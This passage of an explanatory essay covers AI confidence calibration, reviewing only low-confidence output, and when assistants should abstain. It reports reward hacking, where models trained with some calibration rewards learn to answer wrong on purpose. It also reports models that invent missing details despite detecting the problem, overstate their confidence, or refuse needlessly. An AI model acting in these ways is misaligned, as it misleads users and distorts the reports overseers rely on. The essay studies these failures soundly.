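Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast in real data. On 842 questions with an overall accuracy of 28%, they compared agreement among ten samples with a confidence label the model chose, converted to a number. The stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), mainly because it usually stayed close to the average accuracy. Agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), so someone choosing by ECE would have picked the signal that was worse at finding errors.

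A *risk–coverage curve* comes closest to the user's decision. It shows what would happen if the user accepted every answer above some confidence level without checking and treated the rest as though the assistant had declined. For a cut-off t,

coverage(t) = answers with s ≥ t / all answers

risk(t) = wrong answers with s ≥ t / answers with s ≥ t

Lowering the confidence cut-off accepts more answers, and plotting risk against coverage at each cut-off produces the risk-coverage curve. Model A's curve never falls below 10% risk, because any selection from its answers is as good as any other. Model B's curve stays at 1% until coverage reaches 80%, then climbs to 10% as the doubtful answers are accepted. A user can find the highest risk they would accept on the curve and read off how many answers could go unchecked.

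The risk on this curve is the error rate among unchecked answers, not in the finished work. After a user has reviewed 90% of Model A's output, 1% of the whole is wrong, but 10% of the unchecked answers are wrong. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), about AI systems that mark students' work, reports the share of decisions that can be automated while their accuracy stays above a target. At a target of 99%, that share is 80% for Model B and zero for Model A. The error rate among unchecked answers is the better measure if those answers go to different people, since each person would care how likely their own answer is to be wrong.

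### Training for honest confidence

Many reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and become more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess is rewarded as much as a well-founded answer, and a bad guess is not penalized. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, this kind of training raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.40 to 0.46 on question sets it had not covered.

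An alternative is to reward the model's confidence with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score for stating the true probability. One example is the Brier score, where lower is better. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.25.

The Brier score leaves a loophole if it is the only reward. A model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues' method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), adds the usual reward for being right:

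reward = y − (s − y)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability.

Not every proper scoring rule closes this loophole. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which combinations of scoring rule and correctness reward do. One that fails adds 1 for a right answer to the logarithmic score, which is ln(s) for right answers and ln(1 − s) for wrong ones. An honest model then has a negative expected reward whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%, while a deliberately wrong answer at almost zero confidence earns almost zero. A model would therefore score higher on hard questions by being wrong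 on purpose. Tan and colleagues saw models learn to do this on some questions during training on real datasets. The Brier version also fails if the Brier term has more weight than the reward for being right. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses the logarithmic score without this problem, because the model has already given its answer when it is asked for its confidence.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that make a model slightly underconfident or overconfident. In the search model, underestimating the error rate is worse for users than overestimating it by the same factor, so a reward that favors slight underconfidence might suit them better than one that penalizes both mistakes equally.

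RLCR greatly improved calibration on the kinds of question used in training. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with ordinary reinforcement learning, AUROC was 0.69 and 0.50, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On mathematics, ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.26. On other kinds of question, the model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.21, which is better than the 0.46 from ordinary training but still too large for a user to rely on its stated confidence.

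*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines why the gains are limited. Before training, the models studied stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model does, so a model that almost never states low confidence has little chance to learn when it would be right to do so. After RLCR, a newer Qwen model's confidence scores still clustered around a few high values. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

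The proposed remedy is an extra stage before reinforcement learning, in which the model studies its own answers paired with suitable confidence scores from across the whole range. Adding this stage lowered RLCR's ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics but only from 0.69 to 0.71 on general questions. Used alone, the extra stage lowered the original model's ECE on general questions from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC also fell from 0.66 to 0.61, so the confidence scores were better calibrated but less useful for finding errors. All of these experiments used small models, so the effect sizes may not carry over to the largest ones.

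### How well current models do

The best commercial models can state sensible probabilities on short questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that no model could be expected to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than guessing, and the worst, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of the newer models in the test. These scores partly reflect knowledge, since a model that gets more answers right has less uncertainty to express.

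The same stated confidence can also correspond to different accuracy in different leading models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked AI agents 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence on all 123 answers, averaging about 98%, and 83% were marked right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% on 97 answers, averaging 94.5%, and 94.8% of those were marked right. On the 20 answers where it stated 80–89%, only 65% were marked right, so its lower scores were a useful warning. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, so the true gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy is probably smaller. Still, a user who switched between the two assistants would have to interpret "95%"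 differently.

A model's calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. For predictions of a person's age at death to within one year, their stated confidence averaged 34%, although the guesses had less than a 10% chance of being right. This effect of difficulty probably explains much of the very poor calibration on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 questions chosen because earlier models could not answer them. In August 2025, calibration errors on its leaderboard ranged from 34% to 89%, using a measure that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and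 accuracy.

A model can have low calibration error without discriminating well between right and wrong answers. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge whether possible answers to medical questions were true or false. Its calibration error (ECE) was only 0.085, but its AUROC, which measures discrimination, was 0.69.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to estimate that chance for each. It solved nine of the 87 problems that proved suitable, or 10%, though its average estimate was 62%. Its ECE was 0.513, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have had by stating 50% every time. Its AUROC was better, at 0.71, about the same as GPT-5.5's on the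 medical questions. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70, so the ranking could have helped a mathematician decide which problems to work on. With only nine successes, the AUROC is a rough estimate. The model also made its predictions before attempting the problems, which may be harder than judging a finished answer.

### Who needs the numbers to be true

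An organisation that has graded a sample of answers can use confidence scores that are miscalibrated, provided they rank answers well. If it used Model B, it would find that answers marked 80% are right 99% of the time, so it could accept those and review the others. It could also correct the labels before showing them to anyone. Grading Model A's answers would only confirm that 90% of them are right. Poor calibration is therefore much easier to repair than poor discrimination, as long as someone has graded enough answers of the same kind.

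A person using an assistant alone usually has one answer and one confidence figure, with no graded sample to check the figure against. Suppose Model B gives an answer 80% confidence. With the figures in Lijo's example, a 20% chance of error justifies nearly 16 minutes of checking, but the true chance of error is 1%, which justifies less than one minute. Over 100 answers, a user who took Model B's numbers literally would spend about 1,650 minutes checking, compared with 1,234 for Model A. The user would miss fewer errors, but the reduction would not make up for the extra time. Model B's better sorting would help this user only if its numbers were accurate, in which case checking would take about 466 minutes.

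Overconfidence is more harmful. A user who believed GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% confidence would expect 2% of its answers to be wrong, but about 17% were marked wrong in Sánchez's test. Under the same time assumptions, that user would save about 11 minutes of checking per answer but lose about 27 minutes overall, counting missed errors.

Even a model that is well calibrated on average can mislead a particular user. Suppose an assistant states 90% confidence in every answer and is right on 98% of general questions but only 58% of medical ones. If 80% of questions are general and 20% are medical, its overall accuracy is 90% and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. For a nurse who asked only medical questions, 42% of the answers would be wrong.

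## Reviewing only the low-confidence output

An organisation that gets thousands of similar outputs from one system can use a graded sample to decide which ones its staff will review, and accept the rest unchecked. The individual user then no longer decides what to check.

### Choosing a cut-off

The organisation first labels a random pilot sample by hand. It then picks the lowest confidence cut-off that keeps errors in the output above it under a set limit. Staff then review everything below the cut-off and audit a random sample of the rest, because new work may differ from the pilot.

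How much reviewers have to check depends heavily on the error rate they will accept. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* sorted the words in 50 clips of medical speech by how many transcription models agreed on them, then compared them with transcripts a person had corrected. The words with the least agreement made up 2.8% of the total, and 56.3% of them were wrong. The error rate was 17.2% in a middle band with 25.8% of the words, and 0.6% in the other 71.5%. If reviewers caught every error they looked at, reviewing only the lowest-agreement band would lower the overall error rate from 6.4% to 4.9%, enough to meet a limit of 5%. To meet a limit of 1%, they would also have to review the middle band, which would bring the total to about 29% of the words and lower the error rate to 0.4%.

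A pilot sample only estimates these rates, so a cut-off that looks safe in the pilot may let through too many errors elsewhere. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, allow for this. For a cut-off t, let

L(t) = wrong outputs with confidence above t / all outputs

The method uses the pilot to calculate an upper bound on L(t) that allows for bad luck in the sampling. Starting from the most confident outputs, it lowers the cut-off t until that bound reaches the organisation's error limit. Experts label every output below the final cut-off. The error rate in the finished batch is then within the organisation's limit with 95% probability. Lowering the cut-off can only let more errors through, so the method needs no extra allowance for trying many cut-offs. The guarantee covers only the batch from which the pilot came, and it holds even if the confidence scores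 are poor, though experts then have more to label.

Candès and colleagues tested their method on news texts that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had labeled while stating its confidence. They limited errors to 5% and compared the method with a fixed rule that sent experts every text labeled with a stated confidence of 90% or less.

| Task | Errors with no review | Fixed 90% rule: expert labels saved | Fixed 90% rule: errors left | Cut-off from a pilot: expert labels saved | Cut-off from a pilot: errors left |
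|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias | 37.7% | 17.8% | 3.0% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 62.5% | 10.1% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 50.4% | 7.1% | 18.1% | 3.8% |

The remaining error reported for the pilot method is the level that 95% of 1,000 trial runs stayed below. The fixed rule saved more work on all three tasks but exceeded the error limit on two of them. To stay within the limit, experts had to label between 72% and 86% of the texts. A better signal saved considerably more work. When a small program chose between GPT-4o's label and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's for each article, the saving on political bias rose to 42%. The experts' labels already existed, so the experiment counted how many would have been unnecessary and did not measure working time.

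Each task needs its own pilot to test the confidence cut-off. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev, a commercial model that picks a label from a list and gives a confidence score. On the median of 15 tasks, labels with a confidence of 90% or more made up 37.6% of the total and were right 81.5% of the time. On the task of judging empathy in support conversations, labels with that confidence were right only 38.3% of the time, barely above the base rate of 37.1%. A cut-off that worked on the other tasks would have let these labels through without review.

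The pilot also has to be large. A limit of 1% requires about 300 outputs if none is an error above the cut-off, or about 470 if one is, by the arithmetic behind Lijo's audit of 352 answers.

### A test on financial documents

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) estimated the review share for six financial services tasks: extracting fund terms into fixed fields, screening names against a reference list, reconciling account balances, classifying clients under European investment rules, summarising a filing, and comparing terms across four filings. Four language models performed each task three times in each of three set-ups, producing 5,093 scored elements, such as a single fee or a match between two names.

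The plain tool only performed the task. A second version also cited a source passage and gave a confidence level for each element, and it declined to answer if the document did not support an answer. The self-checking version did all of this, then checked its output against the source and corrected it.

Of the 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, 57 could pass a demonstration, in which a single run on a single case had to be entirely right. A stricter standard for everyday use, which 32 met, required 99% accuracy, the same output on every run, citations that existed and, where the tool stated a confidence, an AUROC of at least 0.70. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration, 15 fell short on AUROC, though all 15 had other faults too. A demonstration cannot reveal a low AUROC, because a run with no errors cannot show whether confidence is lower on wrong answers.

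To estimate the share of cases that would need review, Ahuja set a confidence cut-off on half of the cases, allowing at most 1% errors, and applied it to the other half.

| | Plain | Sources and confidence | Self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| AUROC | none | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Review share, cut-off set on other cases | 100% | 49% | 44% |
| Review share, cut-off set with hindsight | 38% | 40% | 47% |
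| Error limit held | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Seconds per run | 9.7 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

Someone who sets the cut-off with hindsight knows where the errors are and can place it just high enough to catch them. On new work, some errors will have higher confidence than any error in the pilot, and a cautious cut-off will also send more correct answers to reviewers. For the tool with sources and confidence, the review share is 40% with hindsight and 49% without it. Ahuja's broader statement that hindsight understates the burden by about 2.7 times comes from the plain tool, where the shares are 38% and 100%.

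That 100% comes more from a rule than from a measurement: Ahuja counts all of the plain tool's output as needing review because, without confidence scores, there is no cut-off to set. But the plain tool made no errors when extracting fund terms, and an organisation that saw this in a large enough pilot could reasonably stop reviewing that task, even without confidence scores. With hindsight, the plain tool needed slightly less review than the one that stated its confidence. Much of the apparent saving may therefore come from knowing which tasks are easy, and less from sorting good answers from bad within a task. Any graded sample would show which tasks are easy.

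Sorting by confidence worked worst on summaries, where the AUROC was 0.52, so reviewers who started with the least confident claims would find errors hardly any faster than if they picked claims at random. With sources and confidence, 5.9% of the elements in the summaries were wrong. To bring that down to 1% by random review, staff would have to check about 83% of the elements. The scoring was also lenient. It tested whether the cited passages occurred in the filing, so a summary that quoted a real passage but misstated its meaning could still count as correct.

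The "17 of 20" result is weak evidence that the error limit holds, because each test used few elements. The 5,093 elements come to about 71 for each combination, including the repeated runs, or about 35 in each half. One missed error in 35 is nearly 3%, so a typical half met the 1% limit only if no errors got through. Even if 2% of a tool's output were still wrong after review, 35 elements would contain no errors about half the time. For the same reason, the difference between 17 and 16 is weak evidence that the self-checking tool is less safe. Its review share was lower than the share it needed with hindsight, which suggests that some of its cut-offs let too much output through without review. It also took 2.3 times as long to run as the plain tool and was no more accurate.

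Ahuja introduced citations, stated confidence and permission to decline together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Reviewers would sort by confidence alone, but the models might have stated different confidence if they hadn't also had to find a source. Nobody reviewed the output, and the calculation assumes that a reviewer would correct every error in the reviewed share. It also counts elements rather than review time. Low-confidence elements are probably harder than average, so reviewing 49% of the elements could take well over 49% of the time.

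Even the answer key can be wrong. In one case Ahuja's key gave the wrong category for a client, so two models lost marks for correct answers while a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake. An organisation that used such a key to set its confidence cut-off would trust the wrong answers.

### When people do the reviewing

The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual practice, in which two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, and a low score served as its confidence that there was no cancer. One radiologist read the scans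 that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the other group's 109,692. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers (338 versus 262), with almost the same number of false alarms (772 versus 765).

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, then counted the cancers that screening had missed and that were found before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial makes a large increase in missed cancers with AI unlikely. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it.

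This saved work with no sign that more errors escaped, but the risk score was not the only change. Hernström and colleagues also let radiologists see the score while reading and, for scans that scored 8 or more, switch on marks over suspicious areas. These marks may have contributed more to the extra cancers found than the choice of one reader or two did. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial cannot show what would happen if low-risk scans went unread. The researchers counted readings but did not time them. The software's settings should have given about a tenth of scans the cut-off score of 10, but only 7.2% received it.

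Staff at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics used to read employers' descriptions of workplace injuries and assign each a set of standard codes, for example for the worker's occupation and the injured part of the body. Since the 2014 survey, a program trained on earlier human coding has assigned a code when its confidence is above a set threshold, and people have assigned the rest. The program assigned 26% of occupation codes in the first year, about 85% of all codes by 2019 and about 92% for 2021–22.

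In 2020 the bureau had staff code every case that mentioned Covid, rather than relying on low confidence to flag them, because the program had never seen any. The share of occupation codes assigned automatically fell from 90% to 65% that year, according to the bureau's yearly figures. Once the training data included Covid cases, the program could code them too. Bureau staff told Nextgov, for *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019), that even the first automatic codes were more accurate than those of trained people, though *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, a paper on the system, acknowledges that it still made "plenty of errors". These accounts show how much coding the staff no longer do, but not how many errors there are in the codes with confidence above the threshold.

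People have reviewed a language model's least confident decisions on a much smaller scale. For *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts checked a model's decisions about data from clinical trial protocols. They agreed with 35 of the 40 least confident decisions, and with all 24 of the others they audited at random. This is consistent with confidence being a useful signal, but 24 decisions are too few to prove it. The error rate among the decisions they did not review could still be almost 12%, close to the 12.5% they found in the low-confidence group.

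*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites larger savings from a 2021 study by Wang and co-authors, which reported cost reductions of 50–96% when people relabelled only the items with the lowest-confidence labels. It also cites 2025 research in which annotators who saw a model's label worked no faster and tended to defer to it. Reviewers who defer will correct fewer errors than assumed in the calculations, even when the confidence cut-off selects the right items.

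An overall error limit can also hide the mistakes that matter most. In *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to find cancer trials that involved genetic or molecular markers. They chose what to review by label instead of confidence. People checked the 274 of 1,800 articles that the model had marked as relevant and accepted its rejections. An audit of 300 articles found two errors, or 0.7%, which would satisfy a 1% limit. But both errors were relevant articles that the model had rejected, and the audit included only 25 relevant articles, so the method had missed 8% of them.

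There was an early sign of this in the same study. The researchers refined their instructions on 100 articles until the model found every relevant one. When they tried the instructions on another 100, the model found six out of seven.

### The full cost of partial review

The review share leaves out the pilot and the audit. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing workload saving in LLM-assisted screening*, include both in a formula for medical literature reviews, in which a model excludes papers that do not qualify. Adapted to other kinds of output, it is

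total work = set-up + (outputs reviewed × time per review) + (share audited × outputs passed × time per audit)

Suppose an organisation labels 500 outputs of a batch as a pilot, reviews 49% of the rest, as in Ahuja's test, and audits a tenth of those that pass without review. If every check takes the same time, this saves about 44% of the work of checking every output in a batch of 10,000, but only about 23% in a batch of 1,000.

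Lai and colleagues were responding to a study that estimated savings of 79–91%, but in which the models excluded 5.6–9.6% of the papers that human screeners had kept. A team that could not accept any such losses would have to reread all the exclusions, which would eliminate most of the saving. A 10% audit that finds no errors doesn't show that the error rate is acceptable, unless the team chose the audit's size to rule out a rate it could not accept.

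Some of the doubtful cases can go to a stronger model before they reach a person. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, describe a *cascade* in which a small model answers first, a larger one takes over when confidence is low, and an expert decides if too much uncertainty remains. The system sets its cut-offs to minimise

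P(error without referral) + λc × computing cost + λa × P(referral to an expert)

where λc and λa express how much computing and an expert's time matter compared with an error. If λa is low, more cases go to experts. Ibrahim and Zaki found that passing Jev's low-confidence labels to a larger language model matched or beat that model's accuracy at between a quarter and half of its cost, although this saves money on computing, not human work.

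Fanconi and van der Schaar assume that referring a case to an expert always reveals the correct answer, but experts are often less reliable than that. Two radiologists reading every scan in the Swedish trial still missed about a quarter of the cancers. Referral reduces errors only if people do better than the model on the cases they receive, which are usually the difficult ones.

### From a queue of documents to a chat

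These methods work best when an organisation handles many outputs of the same kind and can eventually find out which were right. Radiologists look for one disease, and biopsies and later diagnoses reveal many of their mistakes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had years of coded injury reports before it automated anything. Users of a chat assistant ask about unrelated subjects and rarely report whether an answer was correct. Even when two tasks both consist of choosing a label from a list, a cut-off can fail badly on one of them, as it did on Ibrahim and Zaki's empathy task.

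Open-ended answers are also harder to grade. A long answer may contain 20 claims of differing importance, and graders may disagree about whether it is misleading as a whole. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats mammography separately from diagnoses that require a doctor to combine unstructured information. Of the outputs tested, Ahuja's summaries are the most like an ordinary chat answer, and confidence was almost useless for sorting them. A reviewer in Ahuja's setting would at least have the source document, whereas a chat user often has to find one.

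An organisation could still use the procedure for an assistant with a narrow job, such as answering employees' questions about one set of rules. It would grade a few hundred logged answers, set a confidence cut-off, and repeat this when the rules or the model changed. Answers below the cut-off would wait for a member of staff, a delay that matters more in a conversation than in a queue of documents. Someone who asks a general assistant about a houseplant one day and a drug dose the next has neither a graded sample nor a reviewer. The assistant can only give that person the doubtful answer with a warning or decline to give it.

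## When the assistant declines to answer

An assistant that declines a question spares the user a possible wrong answer but withholds a possible right one. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how likely the answer was to be right and how much harm an error would do. Suppose a right answer earns one point, no answer earns nothing and a wrong answer loses λ (lambda) points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

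p − λ(1 − p)

points. Declining earns zero, so the assistant should answer only when this average is above zero, which means

p > λ/(1 + λ)

If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, the penalty λ is 1, and the assistant should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A penalty of 3 raises the confidence threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so the assistant should answer even if it is only guessing.

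The rule depends on a good estimate of p, and an overconfident assistant will answer too often. In Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6 Sol was always at least 90% sure of its answer. At a penalty of 8, the threshold is 89%, so it would have answered every question and lost an average of about half a point per question, while declining them all would have lost nothing.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring is why models keep stating falsehoods confidently even after training meant to prevent it. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it guesses a date, and no chance if it admits that it doesn't know. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's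 birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an AI grader score answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still lead the grader to score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a change that makes a model more honest can appear to make it worse.

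OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but for every hundred questions it gave two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones than GPT-5-thinking-mini. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4.

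Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the effect on four newer models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it declined. All four models gave fewer wrong answers this way, but also fewer right ones, because some of the answers they withheld were correct. Accuracy therefore fell for all four, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have rejected the method.

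Even a more knowledgeable assistant has an incentive to guess, because some facts appear too rarely in the training text for a model to learn reliably, and some questions have no answer that anyone could find. An assistant that searches the web and finds nothing useful must also either guess or decline to answer, and ordinary marking still favours guessing.

The researchers propose stating the penalty in the question itself. The instructions might say that a wrong answer loses three points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. (The 2025 paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 paper.) One model can then do well at every penalty, by guessing when there is no penalty and declining to answer more often when the penalty is high. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that does well at one penalty will do badly at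 another.

The argument is logically sound, because on a test with no penalty for wrong answers, "I don't know" is never the best answer, however unsure the model is. It is less certain how far these tests explain the behaviour of commercial assistants. Developers compete on many of the same leaderboards, yet their models differ widely in how often they guess, so other training choices must matter a great deal. Stating the penalty also helps only if a model acts on it, which the small Qwen models in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment did not always do. Outside a test, users rarely tell an assistant how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect this harm, but consider it impractical because the harm varies by question and user.

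### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes the problem is in the question. A dog owner might write that a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and ask how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. This example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets that tests whether models notice such problems. Some of its questions lack a necessary detail or leave the user's intention unclear. Others rest on a false premise, treat a matter of opinion as fact, concern events after the model's training or have no known answer. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting the information that came before the final question.

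The main measure is *recall*, which is how often the model abstained when it should have. Abstaining includes saying "I don't know", adding a caveat, asking for clarification or answering only part of the question, so a model with a high score can still leave the user with answers to check. Llama 3.1 8B, an older AI model, classifies each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

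The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models declined to answer almost every question in one set with unknown answers, but almost none in a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger versions of the same model did hardly any better than smaller ones. In the best-known result, training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, but this figure comes from only two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, each compared with a similar model without the reasoning training. The two reasoning models often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer, even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Longer reasoning generally made this worse.

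Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied the gap between reasoning and answer. They gave five small open reasoning models mathematics problems with no solution and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models did so on only 17% to 54% of the problems. In some failures the model made up a missing detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge. In others it repeated its reasoning until it reached the response length limit.

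In many of these failures, the model had detected the problem but did not abstain. When the researchers interrupted models that were going in circles and asked for an immediate answer, the models correctly answered "I don't know" in more than half of the cases. A probe of the models' internal activity could usually distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems by the end of the reasoning. Liu and colleagues used such a probe to monitor the reasoning and encourage the model to stop when a problem looked unsolvable. Abstention rose to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on solvable problems from the same collection fell by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

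All the models in both studies are now old or small, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the leading assistants of late 2026. The more lasting finding is that a model can detect a problem while reasoning and still give the user a confident answer.

A model that refused everything would decline every unanswerable question, so a test also has to count needless refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues measured *precision*, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and found it generally high. But precision depends on how common unanswerable questions are. Suppose a model declines 90% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, about 95% of its refusals are appropriate. If only one question in twenty is unanswerable, which may be closer to ordinary use, the same model declines 4.5 unanswerable questions and 4.75 answerable ones in every hundred.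 More than half of its refusals are needless, and each leaves the user to do work the assistant could have done.

### Questions the model cannot answer

The testing firm behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures whether models recognise gaps in their own knowledge. The questions all have answers, and cover business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The benchmark's *hallucination rate* is

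wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

One measure of abstention is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) give rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

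These percentages are easily mistaken for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. If a is accuracy over all the questions and h is the hallucination rate, then a model gives wrong answers to h(1 − a) of the questions, and

share of given answers that are wrong = h(1 − a) / [a + h(1 − a)]

The first two rows of the table are invented examples. The other two combine the published hallucination rates with the benchmark's *net score*, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, and Gemini 4 Carbon has 54. Partial answers count as unanswered here.

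| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Questions answered | Given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 60% | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| Example B | 40% | 10% | 46% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 83% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 63% | 7% |

Example A's hallucination rate is five times Example B's, but its answers are wrong only about twice as often. A model that answered 95% of questions correctly and never declined would have a hallucination rate of 100%, even though only 5% of its answers would be wrong. These questions are also deliberately hard, so users should see fewer errors in ordinary work.

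A low rate can simply mean that a model seldom answers. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with little knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon, whose rate was 4%, must also have left roughly half of the questions or more without a full answer. It was not among the top three on net score, where third place scored 46, so it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

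The net score is harder to raise by refusing, because a model that declines every question scores zero. This scoring is equivalent to setting λ at 1. When the benchmark appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, so most would have scored higher by declining every question. The leading models now score well above zero, even though the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy.

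### What an unanswered question costs

A one-point penalty is a convention and may not match what a user gains or loses. With the search model, one can compare how many minutes it takes to check a draft with how many it takes to do the task alone.

For a draft with a chance q of being wrong, the user spends κ ln(q/q†) minutes on checking. The errors found take (q − q†)R minutes to repair on average, and those that escape waste q†c minutes later. Because q† = κ/(c − R), the total simplifies to

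cost of a draft = κ[1 + ln(q/q†)] + qR

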